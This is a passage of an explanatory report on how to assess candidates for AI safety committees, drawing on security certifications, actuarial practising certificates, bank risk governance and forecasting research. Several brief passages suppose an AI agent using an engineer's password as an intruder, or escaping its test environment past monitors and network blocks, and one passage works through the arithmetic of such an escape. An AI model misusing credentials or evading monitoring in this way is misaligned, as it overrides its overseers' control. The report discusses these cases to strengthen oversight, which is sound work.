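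The experience rule is also broad, since five years in network security and software development security, two of the CISSP's eight domains, would satisfy it. The domains closest to guarding model weights are asset security, identity and access management, and security operations. Together they make up 36% of the exam, so a candidate could be weak in all three and still pass.

### How much of this is leadership

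The CISM covers leadership more fully than the CISSP. ISACA's *What is covered on the CISM exam?* lists governance at 18% of the exam, risk management at 20%, running a security programme at 33% and handling incidents at 29%. The CISSP domain closest to leadership, security and risk management, makes up 16% of that exam. ISACA's *CISM Review Manual* announces a new CISM exam outline from 3 November 2026, so an assessor should ask when a candidate took the exam.

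ISACA also lists 42 tasks that the CISM exam draws on. Several would be useful on a safety committee, such as setting up a process for exceptions to security rules, rehearsing the response to an incident, and finding an incident's root cause. Only two tasks mention senior leadership, and they involve the security manager winning leaders' commitment and reporting to them. A director receives such reports and has to notice what the manager left out. A multiple-choice exam also can't show whether a candidate would refuse the chief executive an exception to the rules.

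### Evidence on certificates and performance

The US National Research Council's 2013 report *Approaches to Professionalization* quotes workshop participants who disagreed about the value of security certificates. Some said the CISSP shows that an applicant has met a minimum level of knowledge. Others knew highly qualified applicants who had no certificate, and a few people with certificates sometimes left them off their CVs. These are informed opinions, but the Council didn't compare the work of certified and uncertified staff.

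That comparison would be hard to make. An employer that requires a certificate has no uncertified staff in the same jobs for comparison, and success in security often means that attacks fail or never start, which is hard to measure. Supervisors' ratings would be easier to collect, but a supervisor who chose someone for their CISSP may rate them higher because of it.

Researchers have instead studied company leaders and data breaches. The three studies below measure leaders' expertise, experience or connections, but not certification.

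Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, studied companies in the S&P 1500 share index from 2005 to 2013. Companies were more likely to report a breach if their chief executive had IT expertise or their board had a technology committee, and less likely if their chief financial officer had IT expertise. The researchers suggested that companies with such a chief executive or committee were better at detecting breaches, while those with such a chief financial officer were better at preventing them.

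*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2021) examined breaches from 2005 to 2017 and found that chief executives with IT expertise were associated with fewer breaches, the reverse of the earlier result. It found some evidence that the link was mainly with breaches of consumer information. The change may come from the longer period or a different method. But almost any result can count in favour of expertise if more reported breaches can mean better detection and fewer can mean better prevention.

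For example, suppose a company has a 20% chance of a breach each year and detects and reports half of its breaches, so the chance of a reported breach is 10%. A new chief executive with IT expertise cuts the chance of a breach to 15% and raises the share the company detects and reports to 80%. The chance of a reported breach is now 12%. The company is safer, but a study that counts reported breaches would suggest that the new chief executive had made it less safe.

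Li, Krause and Withers (2026), in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, studied chief executives who had worked in IT and boards that shared directors with technology firms, using Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. Both reduced the likelihood of a breach at larger companies compared with smaller ones, and each had a stronger effect when the other was present. Frontier AI developers are themselves technology firms, so all their directors have a tie to one, and that tie can't distinguish among them.

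Companies don't choose their leaders at random either. A company that expects attacks has more reason to hire a chief executive who knows IT, which would make such executives look less effective than they are. A well-run company may hire one and also spend more on security, which would overstate the benefit of expertise. The three studies' abstracts give the direction of each link but not its size, so a board that reads only the abstracts can't tell whether expertise prevents one breach in three or one in a hundred.

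Theft of model weights may not appear in such data, since a thief can copy weights without touching any customer's records. So the studies are weak evidence that technical experience at the top of a company helps, and they provide no evidence about certificates. The 2017 result on technology committees suggests that assessors shouldn't mark a candidate down because reported incidents rose during the candidate's time in charge, at least until they know whether the company had started looking harder for incidents.

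### Whether to make security a profession

In 2010, a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded that existing cybersecurity certificates created "a dangerously false sense of security". CSIS's *A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity*, by Karen Evans and Franklin Reeder, gives two reasons. People and employers were spending scarce money on credentials that did not demonstrably improve their ability to deal with security risks. The credentials also mostly tested whether someone could document compliance with rules, rather than the more important ability to prevent or respond to an attack.

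Evans and Reeder wanted to keep certification but make it tougher, with a supervised practical part. They compared security to medicine in the 19th century, when many practitioners were self-taught and only some were competent.

Kubota, a journalist at FederalNewsRadio, reported that ISC2 responded by surveying 700 security professionals. An overwhelming majority opposed a government-run board of examiners, according to ExecutiveGov. The survey doesn't refute the criticism, because ISC2 was defending its own product and many of the people it asked had probably paid for a certificate. ISC2's director, Hord Tipton, gave a better answer in Hoover (2010), *Next In Cybersecurity Certifications*. He said ISC2 doesn't sell the CISSP as proof that the holder is an expert in everything, though people wrongly take it that way.

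The security researcher Michal Zalewski thought the commission's criticism of certificates was probably right. But in a mailing list post, Zalewski (2010), *Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency*, he found it bizarre to use that criticism as an argument for a new federal certificate. Dan Geer, a member of the commission, replied the same day in Geer (2010), *Re*, that he didn't like certification either but expected it anyway, because demand for security experts exceeded supply and the shortage was attracting charlatans. AI safety could have the same problem if several companies need to fill new committees at once.

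The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) proposed two conditions for professionalizing an occupation. First, the occupation must have stable knowledge requirements and roles, clear boundaries and career ladders, and agreed ethical standards. Second, there must be credible evidence of a deficiency in the existing workforce, such as missing skills or poor accountability. Even then, the benefits must outweigh the drawbacks. The Council thought cybersecurity as a whole was too broad and changing too fast to professionalize, though some occupations within it might be ready sooner.

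The Council also worried that an exam might be out of date by the time experts agree on it, and that credential holders might stop learning anything it doesn't cover. Employers might become overconfident about who is best for a job and turn away self-taught hackers, who include some of the field's most skilled people. The Council suggested encouraging credentials before requiring them, because requiring them would worsen the shortage of workers.

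Two federal organisations whose digital forensics experts testified in court reached opposite conclusions about the same credential. One wanted all its experts certified to make them more credible witnesses. The other discouraged certification because a capable expert might fail the exam, and a lawyer could then use the failure against them. A company that requires its directors to sit an exam has a similar problem, because a failed attempt could appear in a lawsuit years later.

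The Council thought it was probably too early to license security workers broadly. The ACM had objected to licensing software engineers because nobody knew enough to vouch for the result. The Council gave a similar reason and added that security workers also face human opponents. Directors overseeing AI safety don't meet the Council's first condition today, since their committees are new and each model changes what they need to know. The second condition is worth adding to any plan for a directors' credential. Before building an exam, the certifying body should give some serving directors a flawed evaluation report and see how many find the flaw.

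### Chartered status in the United Kingdom

Britain has gone further towards making cyber security a profession. The UK Cyber Security Council became an independent body in 2021 and received a Royal Charter in 2022, which lets it award chartered titles. It first piloted these in two specialisms: governance and risk management, and secure system architecture and design. Markus Strauss, a software executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Security Council Creates Chartered Qualification for Industry Pros*, called the pilot a good first step but wanted tighter control over course content and which certificates count. More than 100 people from the pilots joined the register, according to National Technology News' *Cyber Security Council welcomes first cohort of chartered professionals*.

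There are now four titles: Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Security Council Launches Associate Cyber Security Profession* reports that Associates commit to 75 hours of professional development over three years. The CISSP and CISM each require more hours, but the assessment for a title is more thorough. CIISec's *Candidate Guidance UKCSC all Specialisms Process A V2.0* (2025) requires applicants to submit written evidence against the Council's standard and to apply separately for each specialism. CIISec, one of the bodies that assess applicants, also interviews them. In security testing, applicants must also show their technical knowledge through an exam, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Application guide*.

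According to The Cyber Scheme's *Professional Registration*, a chartered professional should be an acknowledged expert in one specialism and have significant practical knowledge of several. This standard partly addresses the commission's complaint that certificates rewarded paperwork. It also means an assessor should ask which specialism someone is chartered in, because people chartered in governance and people chartered in testing may have very different skills.

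Few people have applied so far. The UK Cyber Security Council added 386 people to its register in the year to March 2025, up from 231 the year before, according to its *Trustee Report* (2025). teiss's *The associate cyber security professional registration* puts the total at over 1,000. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) estimates the workforce at about 143,000, so fewer than one in a hundred were registered. The American software engineering exam also had few takers while nobody required it.

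Employers and lawmakers could change this. In *A new cyber profession for government* (UK government, 2026), a department describes matching its cyber roles to the Practitioner, Principal and Chartered titles. The Cyber Scheme (2026) asked Parliament in January to write the titles into a cybersecurity bill, so that companies the bill covers would have to "have regard to" them. The Cyber Scheme assesses applicants for the titles, so it would gain from the change.

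An assessor should also check which chartered title a candidate holds. Professional Security's *Engineer registration* explains that CIISec can now also assess people for Chartered Engineer, which recognises broader engineering competence. The Security Institute runs a separate title, Chartered Security Professional, whose name differs by only one word from the Council's Chartered Cyber Security Professional.

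### A rule for the assessor

Security credentials score as follows on the 0-to-2 scale used earlier for the three invented candidates, where 0 means no evidence and 2 means closely similar work.

| What the candidate has | What it may count for | What it may not count for |
|---|---|---|
| A pass in the CISSP or CISM exam, without the certification | Knowing the basic terms; no points | Any experience |
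| The CISSP | 1 for the security of weights, if the candidate's work included controlling access, guarding data or security operations | Leadership |
| The CISM | 1 for the security of weights; 1 for incident reports, if the candidate has handled incidents | Independence from management |
| A Chartered Cyber Security Professional title | 1 in the competence closest to the specialism, and a strong reason to ask about the work behind it | Specialisms the candidate wasn't assessed in |

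None of these should earn points for interpreting evaluations or using the committee's powers. Only the work itself can earn a 2. A candidate should not lose points for lacking a certificate, since many capable security people never took an exam.

The assessor can then ask five questions to find out whether the candidate has led security work or only holds the certificate.

1. **What was the most valuable thing you protected, and how many people could copy it when you arrived and when you left?** A leader will probably know both numbers roughly, and who complained when the second was lower. A candidate who describes the access policy but can't say what it changed may only have written it.
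2. **When did you refuse a security exception to someone senior, and what did it cost you?** The assessor should then ask the senior person for their version.
3. **Which incident on your watch did you learn about latest, and why?** A candidate who reports no incidents in ten years was either very lucky or not looking.
4. **Which risk did you knowingly leave in place?** No company can afford to fix everything. A good answer names the risk, who accepted it in writing and what would have made the candidate reopen the decision.
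5. **Suppose the intruder is one of the company's own AI agents, using an engineer's password. What would you check first, and what would you need someone else to judge?** A strong candidate might start with what that password can reach and whether anyone can cancel it within minutes. They should also say that they'd need an evaluator to work out why the agent did it.

A candidate who answers the first four questions well but not the fifth could still be a good choice for a committee that has an evaluator, because the evaluator can teach them how agents behave. Teaching a new director to refuse the chief executive would be much harder.

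## Borrowing from actuarial and financial risk qualifications

Actuaries put a price on events that may be decades away, such as a pension fund running short of money. Financial risk managers estimate how much a bank could lose on a very bad day. Both deal with tail risk, meaning rare events with very large losses, and employers take their qualifications seriously. A certifying body for directors could copy much from these qualifications, but it should first find out which of these professionals' judgments anyone can check.

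### How an actuary qualifies

In the United Kingdom, trainee actuaries take exams set by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA). They start with statistics, financial mathematics and economics, move on to actuarial practice, and finish with a specialism such as pensions or life insurance. Most study while working in an actuarial job, and they must record supervised experience before becoming Fellows, so qualifying usually takes several years. Members must follow a professional code, and a tribunal can expel those who break it.

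Some senior actuarial roles require a practising certificate as well as Fellowship. The IFoA's *Practising Certificates Handbook* (2026) lists seven, including chief actuary of an insurer and the actuary who advises a pension scheme's trustees. Applicants must have completed a course on the role within the past two years. They must also disclose anything that bears on their suitability, such as a bankruptcy, and show that they meet every listed competency.

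The competencies go well beyond calculation. A chief actuary has to explain to the board how uncertain the advice is, challenge the board's proposals, and raise concerns with regulators where appropriate. First-time applicants describe a specific occasion when they showed each competency, and a panel of experienced actuaries usually reads the application without knowing who the applicant is.

A safety committee needs people who will do these things, and the director courses and security exams don't test for them. But the panel relies mostly on the applicant's own account, and a well-written account of a disagreement with a board may not mean the applicant handled it well. The example can come from volunteering, and both the interview and the reference are optional.

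A certificate costs £1,140 and lasts 12 months. Holders declare each year that they still meet the criteria, and every third year they have to explain how. They do 30 hours of training a year, at least half of it technical and relevant to the role. A holder who renews even a day late has to resign the appointment until they receive a new certificate. The IFoA can also attach conditions, such as extra training, or revoke a certificate if it learns of serious concerns about the holder's work.

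The IFoA awards a certificate for a type of role and does not vouch for the holder's competence in any particular post. The insurer's directors or the scheme's trustees must make their own enquiries. IFoA's *Regulation of Chief Actuaries under the Solvency II regime* (2015) explains that a chief actuary also needs approval from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers. Similarly, a certificate might show that someone is fit to sit on a frontier developer's safety committee, but Anthropic's trustees would still have to ask whether that person had read Anthropic's safety framework.

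The IFoA has also removed some requirements. Applicants previously had to wait three years after qualifying, but the IFoA's *Practising Certificates Scheme FAQs* confirms that they can now apply at once. The IFoA's *Proud of the standard* adds that actuaries who review the work of life insurers no longer need a certificate. Dropping the waiting period makes sense if the panel examines what applicants have done, and it would make even more sense in AI, where few people have had time to gain long experience.

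Such a scheme can operate with few holders, and a panel can still review their applications carefully. According to IFoA's *Annual Report Practising Certificates Committee 2019* (2019), 777 people held the certificate for pension scheme actuaries in August 2019, but one type of life insurance certificate had only seven holders.

### The Financial Risk Manager

The Financial Risk Manager (FRM) certification is a shorter route. GARP, which also runs the AI certificate described earlier, awards it to people who pass two multiple-choice exams and have two years of relevant full-time work experience. A candidate can finish the exams in about a year. The FRM covers the main ways banks lose money and the models used to measure those risks.

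No law reserves a job for holders of the Financial Risk Manager (FRM) title, so losing it doesn't stop anyone from working. The exams also can't show whether a candidate would tell a chief executive to sell a profitable investment. But an assessor could reasonably treat the FRM as evidence that a candidate understands risk models, including how to compare a model's predictions with what happened, which is among the most useful things a director could learn from finance.

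### A risk estimate that anyone can check

Many banks use a measure called value-at-risk. A bank might state that on 99% of days its traders will lose no more than £10 million. A day when they lose more is called an "exception". There are about 250 trading days in a year, so an accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions a year.

Under international rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), supervisors sort models into three zones by their number of exceptions. The zone affects a multiplier that supervisors use to set how much capital the bank must hold. The last two columns of the table follow from the binomial distribution, which assumes that exceptions on different days are independent.

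| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if losses exceed the limit on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | 89% | 13% |
| 5–9 | Amber | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 65% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.025% | 22% |

An accurate model would land in the red zone about once in 4,000 years, so a supervisor who sees ten exceptions can be fairly sure that something is wrong. Amber is harder to interpret. In *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, Saudi Arabia's central bank (SAMA), which follows the Basel rules, encourages banks in that zone to present more information about their model before SAMA acts. Even after 250 days of evidence, a bad model has a 13% chance of a green result.

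The test works because the result arrives the next day, while the bank still holds roughly the investments the model measured. The Basel Committee, which wrote the rules, chose one-day losses for this reason. Over ten days, a large bank's traders change their positions so much that comparing predicted and actual losses would mean little. This problem is larger for AI developers. A forecast of what GPT-5.6 Sol would do in a year might never be tested fairly, because OpenAI released its successor within months.

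Counting exceptions also doesn't measure their size. A bank with two exceptions stays in the green zone whether it lost £11 million on those days or £5 billion. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee began basing capital requirements for trading mainly on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, but it kept the count of exceptions as a check on models. A director who reads that a safeguard failed only twice should likewise ask how bad the failures were.

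### Risks too rare for a career

Insurers face slower risks. Solvency II, the EU's insurance law, requires them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Suppose an actuary sets an insurer's capital at that level and a critic thinks the true risk of ruin is one in 50 a year. The insurer has an 82% chance of surviving the actuary's 40-year career if the actuary is right, and a 45% chance if the critic is right. Forty years without ruin would therefore favour the actuary's estimate by less than two to one.

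Supervisors can partly overcome this by watching many insurers. If 1,000 of them held exactly the minimum capital, about five a year should run out on average. But a single market crash can hit hundreds of insurers at once, so several years with few failures may mean only that no crash has happened. There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than insurers, and a catastrophe at one of them could affect everybody.

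The same arithmetic applies to two people who disagree about AI. Suppose one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and the other at 5%. After *n* years without one, the evidence favours the first person by a factor of

(0.99 / 0.95)^*n*

The factor is about 1.04 after one year and about 1.5 after ten years, which would move an observer from even odds to only 60% confidence in the lower estimate. Reaching a factor of 20, which is fairly strong evidence, would take about 73 years.

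Even then, the observer would need luck, because if the true risk is 1% a year, there is a 52% chance of a catastrophe within those 73 years. A single catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by a factor of five, cancelling the evidence from about 39 quiet years, but nobody could use that result if the catastrophe killed everyone.

The calculation generously assumes that the risk stays the same each year, although each new model changes it. It also assumes that the forecasters don't affect the result. A director who estimates the risk at 5% may persuade the company to add safeguards that reduce it to 1%. Later years without an incident would make this director look like the worse judge, even though the warning was right and useful.

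Scoring Paul Christiano's estimate of a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within a year won't reveal much about its accuracy either. A year without such an event is only 1.04 times as likely under a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% as under Christiano's.

No certifying body can therefore honestly claim that a director's estimates of AI catastrophe are accurate, however long the director's career. It can test whether the director handles the parts of such an estimate properly, because some of the parts happen often. (Scoring forecasts of ordinary events is a separate source of evidence.)

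Suppose an AI agent tries to leave its test environment in 10% of runs, the monitors miss 10% of attempts, and the network blocks fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, an agent gets out unnoticed in one run in 1,000. A company can check each figure with a few hundred drills. But if the blocks fail in half of the attempts the monitors miss, perhaps because both depend on the same server, an agent gets out unnoticed in five runs in 1,000. An examiner could give candidates the first calculation and see who asks whether the monitors and the blocks depend on the same system.

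Actuaries work in a similar way. They can't wait 200 years to check an estimate, but every year they can compare the deaths and claims they predicted with those that occurred. The weak point is how they combine the parts into an estimate of the risk of disaster, and someone other than the actuary needs to be able to question that step.

### Equitable Life

Equitable Life, the world's oldest mutual (customer-owned) life insurer, had sold policies that guaranteed a minimum income in retirement. When market rates fell below the guaranteed ones, it paid smaller final bonuses to customers who used the guarantee. In 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disallowed this. The ruling left the insurer with a liability of £1.5 billion and forced it to close to new business, according to the official page for Penrose's *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (2004).

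That was less than 5% of its £32 billion in funds. Lord Penrose, who led the government's inquiry, thought such claims should not have brought Equitable down. He found that it had been paying bonuses its assets couldn't support, which had cost the fund £1.8 billion by the end of 2000, the minister Ruth Kelly told Parliament (Hansard, 2004). Equitable nevertheless met the minimum capital requirements, and its published accounts didn't show how weak it was, according to the Geneva Association (2016), an insurance research body. It recorded no liability for the guarantees until 1998.

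In 1982, Roy Ranson became Equitable's appointed actuary, the person responsible for valuing what it owed. From 1991 to 1997 he was also its chief executive. According to Penrose, Ranson didn't tell the board about the risks that the guarantees created for other customers, or about the business risks in how he managed the fund. The non-executive directors relied on him for nearly all their actuarial information, so they had almost no power to change his decisions. Penrose left it to the courts and Ranson's professional institute to judge whether Ranson had breached a duty.

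The Independent reported that the non-executives argued they lacked the actuarial skill to challenge management. Penrose wanted directors to accept personal responsibility in future. The regulators also contributed by letting one man hold both jobs for more than six years, as the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman later found.

Equitable already had a qualified expert in a role that the law reserved for actuaries, so another expert reporting to Ranson would probably have made little difference. The board needed members who could ask what would happen to everyone else's bonuses if the guarantees had to be paid in full. A director can ask that without being an actuary, but needs to know that the guarantees exist and cost money when rates fall.

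### What the profession changed

The government then asked the economist Sir Derek Morris to review the actuarial profession. HM Treasury's *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (2005) describes several ways the profession had made mistakes harder to catch. A conduct rule had stopped actuaries from criticising fellow appointed actuaries. The audit did not cover the appointed actuary's calculation of an insurer's liabilities, and no other actuary had to check it. The disciplinary system relied on complaints, although customers might not discover bad advice for many years.

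Morris also found an "understanding gap" between actuaries and their clients. Many clients admitted that they neither scrutinised the advice nor asked anyone else to. He recommended that the insurers' trade association consider training non-executive directors to question actuaries, and that a new standard require actuaries to write advice that clients can probe. A directors' certificate would address only half of a similar gap in AI. The other half is the quality of what managers send to the board, since many competent people would struggle to interpret a slide reading "11.3 hours".

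The main reform was independent oversight. Morris thought that self-regulation would not restore public confidence, but that a dedicated regulator would be disproportionate for a profession with only 4,500 fully qualified practising members. He gave the job to the Financial Reporting Council, which already oversaw accountants. One of its bodies took over in April 2006, and the council set up a separate board for actuarial standards, according to the Professional Oversight Board's *The Actuarial Profession's progress in implementing the recommendations made to it* (2006). Frontier AI developers have far fewer safety directors than the profession had members, so the case for using an existing body is even stronger.

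Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO escapes action* reports that a watchdog decided not to investigate Ranson, Equitable's former chief executive, because he was 73, retired and unlikely to work in finance again. Many people join boards late in their careers, so the threat of losing an AI safety certificate may not worry them much. Publishing the reasons for a revocation might worry them more, because it could still damage their reputations.

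### Did the banks' risk managers have enough power?

At Equitable, the man who understood the risks also ran the company. One explanation of the 2008 financial crisis is that banks had nearly the opposite problem, because they employed people to judge risk but didn't let them stop profitable business.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested this idea on American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. For the 2010 version of the paper, they hand-collected data on how the 74 largest listed holding companies organised risk management, and combined it into an index of the risk function's strength and independence. The index included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

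Banks that scored higher in 2006, before the crisis, held fewer mortgage securities without government backing. They also had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The published version adds that they had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets later, other things being equal.

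A bank's caution might lead it both to appoint a powerful risk officer and to avoid risky mortgages. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any differences between banks that don't change. They also allowed for the possibility that past risk affects how a bank organises its controls. Their results could still be misleading if banks became more cautious during the period, so the study is good evidence of a link between powerful risk officers and lower risk, but weaker evidence that the officers' power reduced the risk.

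The study also can't show whether a risk officer's power matters more than their credentials, because its index combines standing with experience and doesn't record whether anyone held an FRM. It does suggest that an assessor who looks only at what a risk officer knows will miss something important.

American lawmakers responded to the 2008 financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required larger banks to have a board risk committee with relevant experience, and the largest to have a chief risk officer who reports to both that committee and the chief executive. A Cleveland Federal Reserve paper, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, points out that such a rule might change nothing, because banks could comply on paper and treat it as a nuisance. An AI company could likewise appoint a certified director and ignore their advice.

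How a board uses its authority may also matter. *Risk governance*, a later study of American banks, found that banks whose boards adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept performed better. These banks may differ from others in other ways, but a safety committee can copy the practice with little effort by writing down how much risk it will accept before it sees the test results.

A director has to both notice a mistake and change the decision to prevent it, so the chance of prevention is the product of the two probabilities. For example, a director who has an 80% chance of noticing a fatal flaw in a safety case, but only a 20% chance of then changing the decision, prevents the mistake 16% of the time. A less skilled director who notices the flaw 40% of the time, but can change the decision in 60% of those cases, prevents it 24% of the time. If a company's committee can't stop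 a release, giving it that power may do more good than sending its members on another course.

### A certificate for one role

The most useful thing to borrow from the actuaries is a certificate for a named role, which expires and which somebody can take away. Its wording should say plainly what the assessors did and didn't examine. For example:

> The holder has met the standard for members of a frontier AI developer's safety committee. Assessors tested the holder on a disputed evaluation and a flawed safety case. They also confirmed one occasion when the holder opposed a senior colleague by checking with someone else who was there. They did not assess how accurately the holder estimates catastrophic risk, or the holder's knowledge of any particular company. This certificate is valid for 12 months. It does not cover anyone who sits on the safety committee of a company they work for.

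The rule in the last sentence comes from Equitable, and would have kept Sam Altman off OpenAI's safety committee in 2024, however well he might have done in the assessment. Requiring confirmation by another person fixes the weakest part of the IFoA's process, and a panel with only a few dozen applicants has time to make the calls.

The IFoA can discipline members who take a reserved role without a certificate. AI has no equivalent profession, so the company would have to set the rule itself. Its bylaws could bar a committee member from voting from the day their certificate lapses. The company should also report the lapse to whoever appoints its directors, since a chief executive might be content to leave the seat empty.

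## Testing judgment with forecasts

Because a director's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe can't be checked within a career, a certifying body could ask candidates to forecast near-term events, such as whether a company will release a model by March. American intelligence agencies have funded years of research on people who make near-term forecasts. The certifying body would need to show that the scores are relevant to a safety committee's work.

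### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for several questions is the average:

Brier score = Σ(*p* − *o*)² / *n*

Here *p* is the forecast, *o* is the outcome and *n* is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

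Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, answered the same five questions.

| Will this happen by the end of the quarter? | Outcome | Ana | Squared error | Ben | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a model it has announced | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| A court blocks a new AI law | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| A chip maker's revenue falls | No | 10% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0025 |
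| A developer reports that a model got out of a test environment | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Two developers merge | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.068** | | **0.164** |

Ben was closer than Ana on four questions but scored worse because of one confident mistake. Without that question, he would have scored 0.0025 and Ana 0.045.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Two of the five events happened, so a third person who answered 40% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, but would have scored 0.24 and given no indication of which two would happen.

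Some researchers use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for every possible answer. This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so an assessor should ask which formula a candidate's score uses.

### People who stay accurate

In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts on politics and economics. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, reports that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Those with a strong need for definite answers, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", did worse than the more flexible "foxes". The experts were anonymous and had nothing to gain from accuracy, so the study may understate how well people can forecast when they try.

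From 2011, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament in which five teams competed on more than 200 questions, such as whether Chinese and Japanese forces would clash in the East China Sea. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Each year it picked out its most accurate 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a finding that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

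AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year. Only about 2% would have kept it if the status had been pure luck. Tetlock and his co-authors report no decline towards the average that year. But some of the persistence may come from working in elite teams, which a director sitting an exam alone wouldn't have.

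Training also improved forecasts. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned some forecasters to a course that took less than an hour. It taught them to start from similar past cases, average independent estimates, update on new evidence and watch for common biases. Their Brier scores were 6 to 12% better than the untrained group's, depending on the year. This is stronger evidence that training works than the NACD and INSEAD course descriptions offer for much longer courses. Taking part in an earlier year made no significant difference by itself.

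Forecasters who said they had used similar past cases did particularly well, though they may have done so mostly on questions where good comparisons existed. A director can easily do the same. If managers promise that a safeguard will be ready by June, the director can ask how many of the last ten safeguards were ready on time.

### Cooke's classical model

A tournament takes months to produce a score. Roger Cooke's classical model avoids the wait by using seed questions, whose answers the examiner knows and the experts don't. For each question, experts give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes the model's two scores, calibration and informativeness. The informativeness score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can include the truth by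 giving very wide ones. The model multiplies the two scores to set each expert's weight.

The three values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The mismatch is

*D* = 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in a band and *p* is the share that should have. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a *D* at least this large, using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Take ten seed questions. An expert with 1, 4, 5 and 0 true answers in the four bands scores about 0.68. An expert with 3, 2, 2 and 3 has given ranges that are much too narrow and scores about 0.002. Even if the second expert were three times as informative, the first would get more than 100 times the weight.

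*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the model's 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate. Cooke wrote in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting by experts doesn't correlate with citations or status, so a company that picks a safety director from a list of famous names may not get a good forecaster.

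It is harder to show that a good score on seed questions carries over to questions without known answers. In an early comparison, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, and scored them with a measure taken from the model's own formula. A fairer method uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. When researchers did this with forecasts about invasive carp in Lake Erie, the advantage of Cooke's weights shrank but didn't disappear.

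*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data from 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Weighting experts by performance improved the combined best guesses by 65% over simply combining each expert's middle value. But combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights already gave a 46% improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how unsure they were, which a safety committee can do without testing anyone.

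The usual number of seed questions is also small. Bolger and Rowe, cited in the 2020 comparison, argue that ten are too few to judge calibration and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two calibrations would take 1,546 judgments. Similar seed questions provide even less information, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this. Ten questions about one developer's models might provide only as much information as three or four independent ones.

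### Forecasts of AI progress

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts on 172 questions. The outcomes of 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to advances that AI later made.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
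|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these outcomes were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, all four would happen about once in 32,000 tries. But they aren't independent, because faster progress in language models would make all of them more likely. At the other extreme, if the four always happened together, they would be no more surprising than one event with a 2.3% chance. The table is good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but it is weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be.

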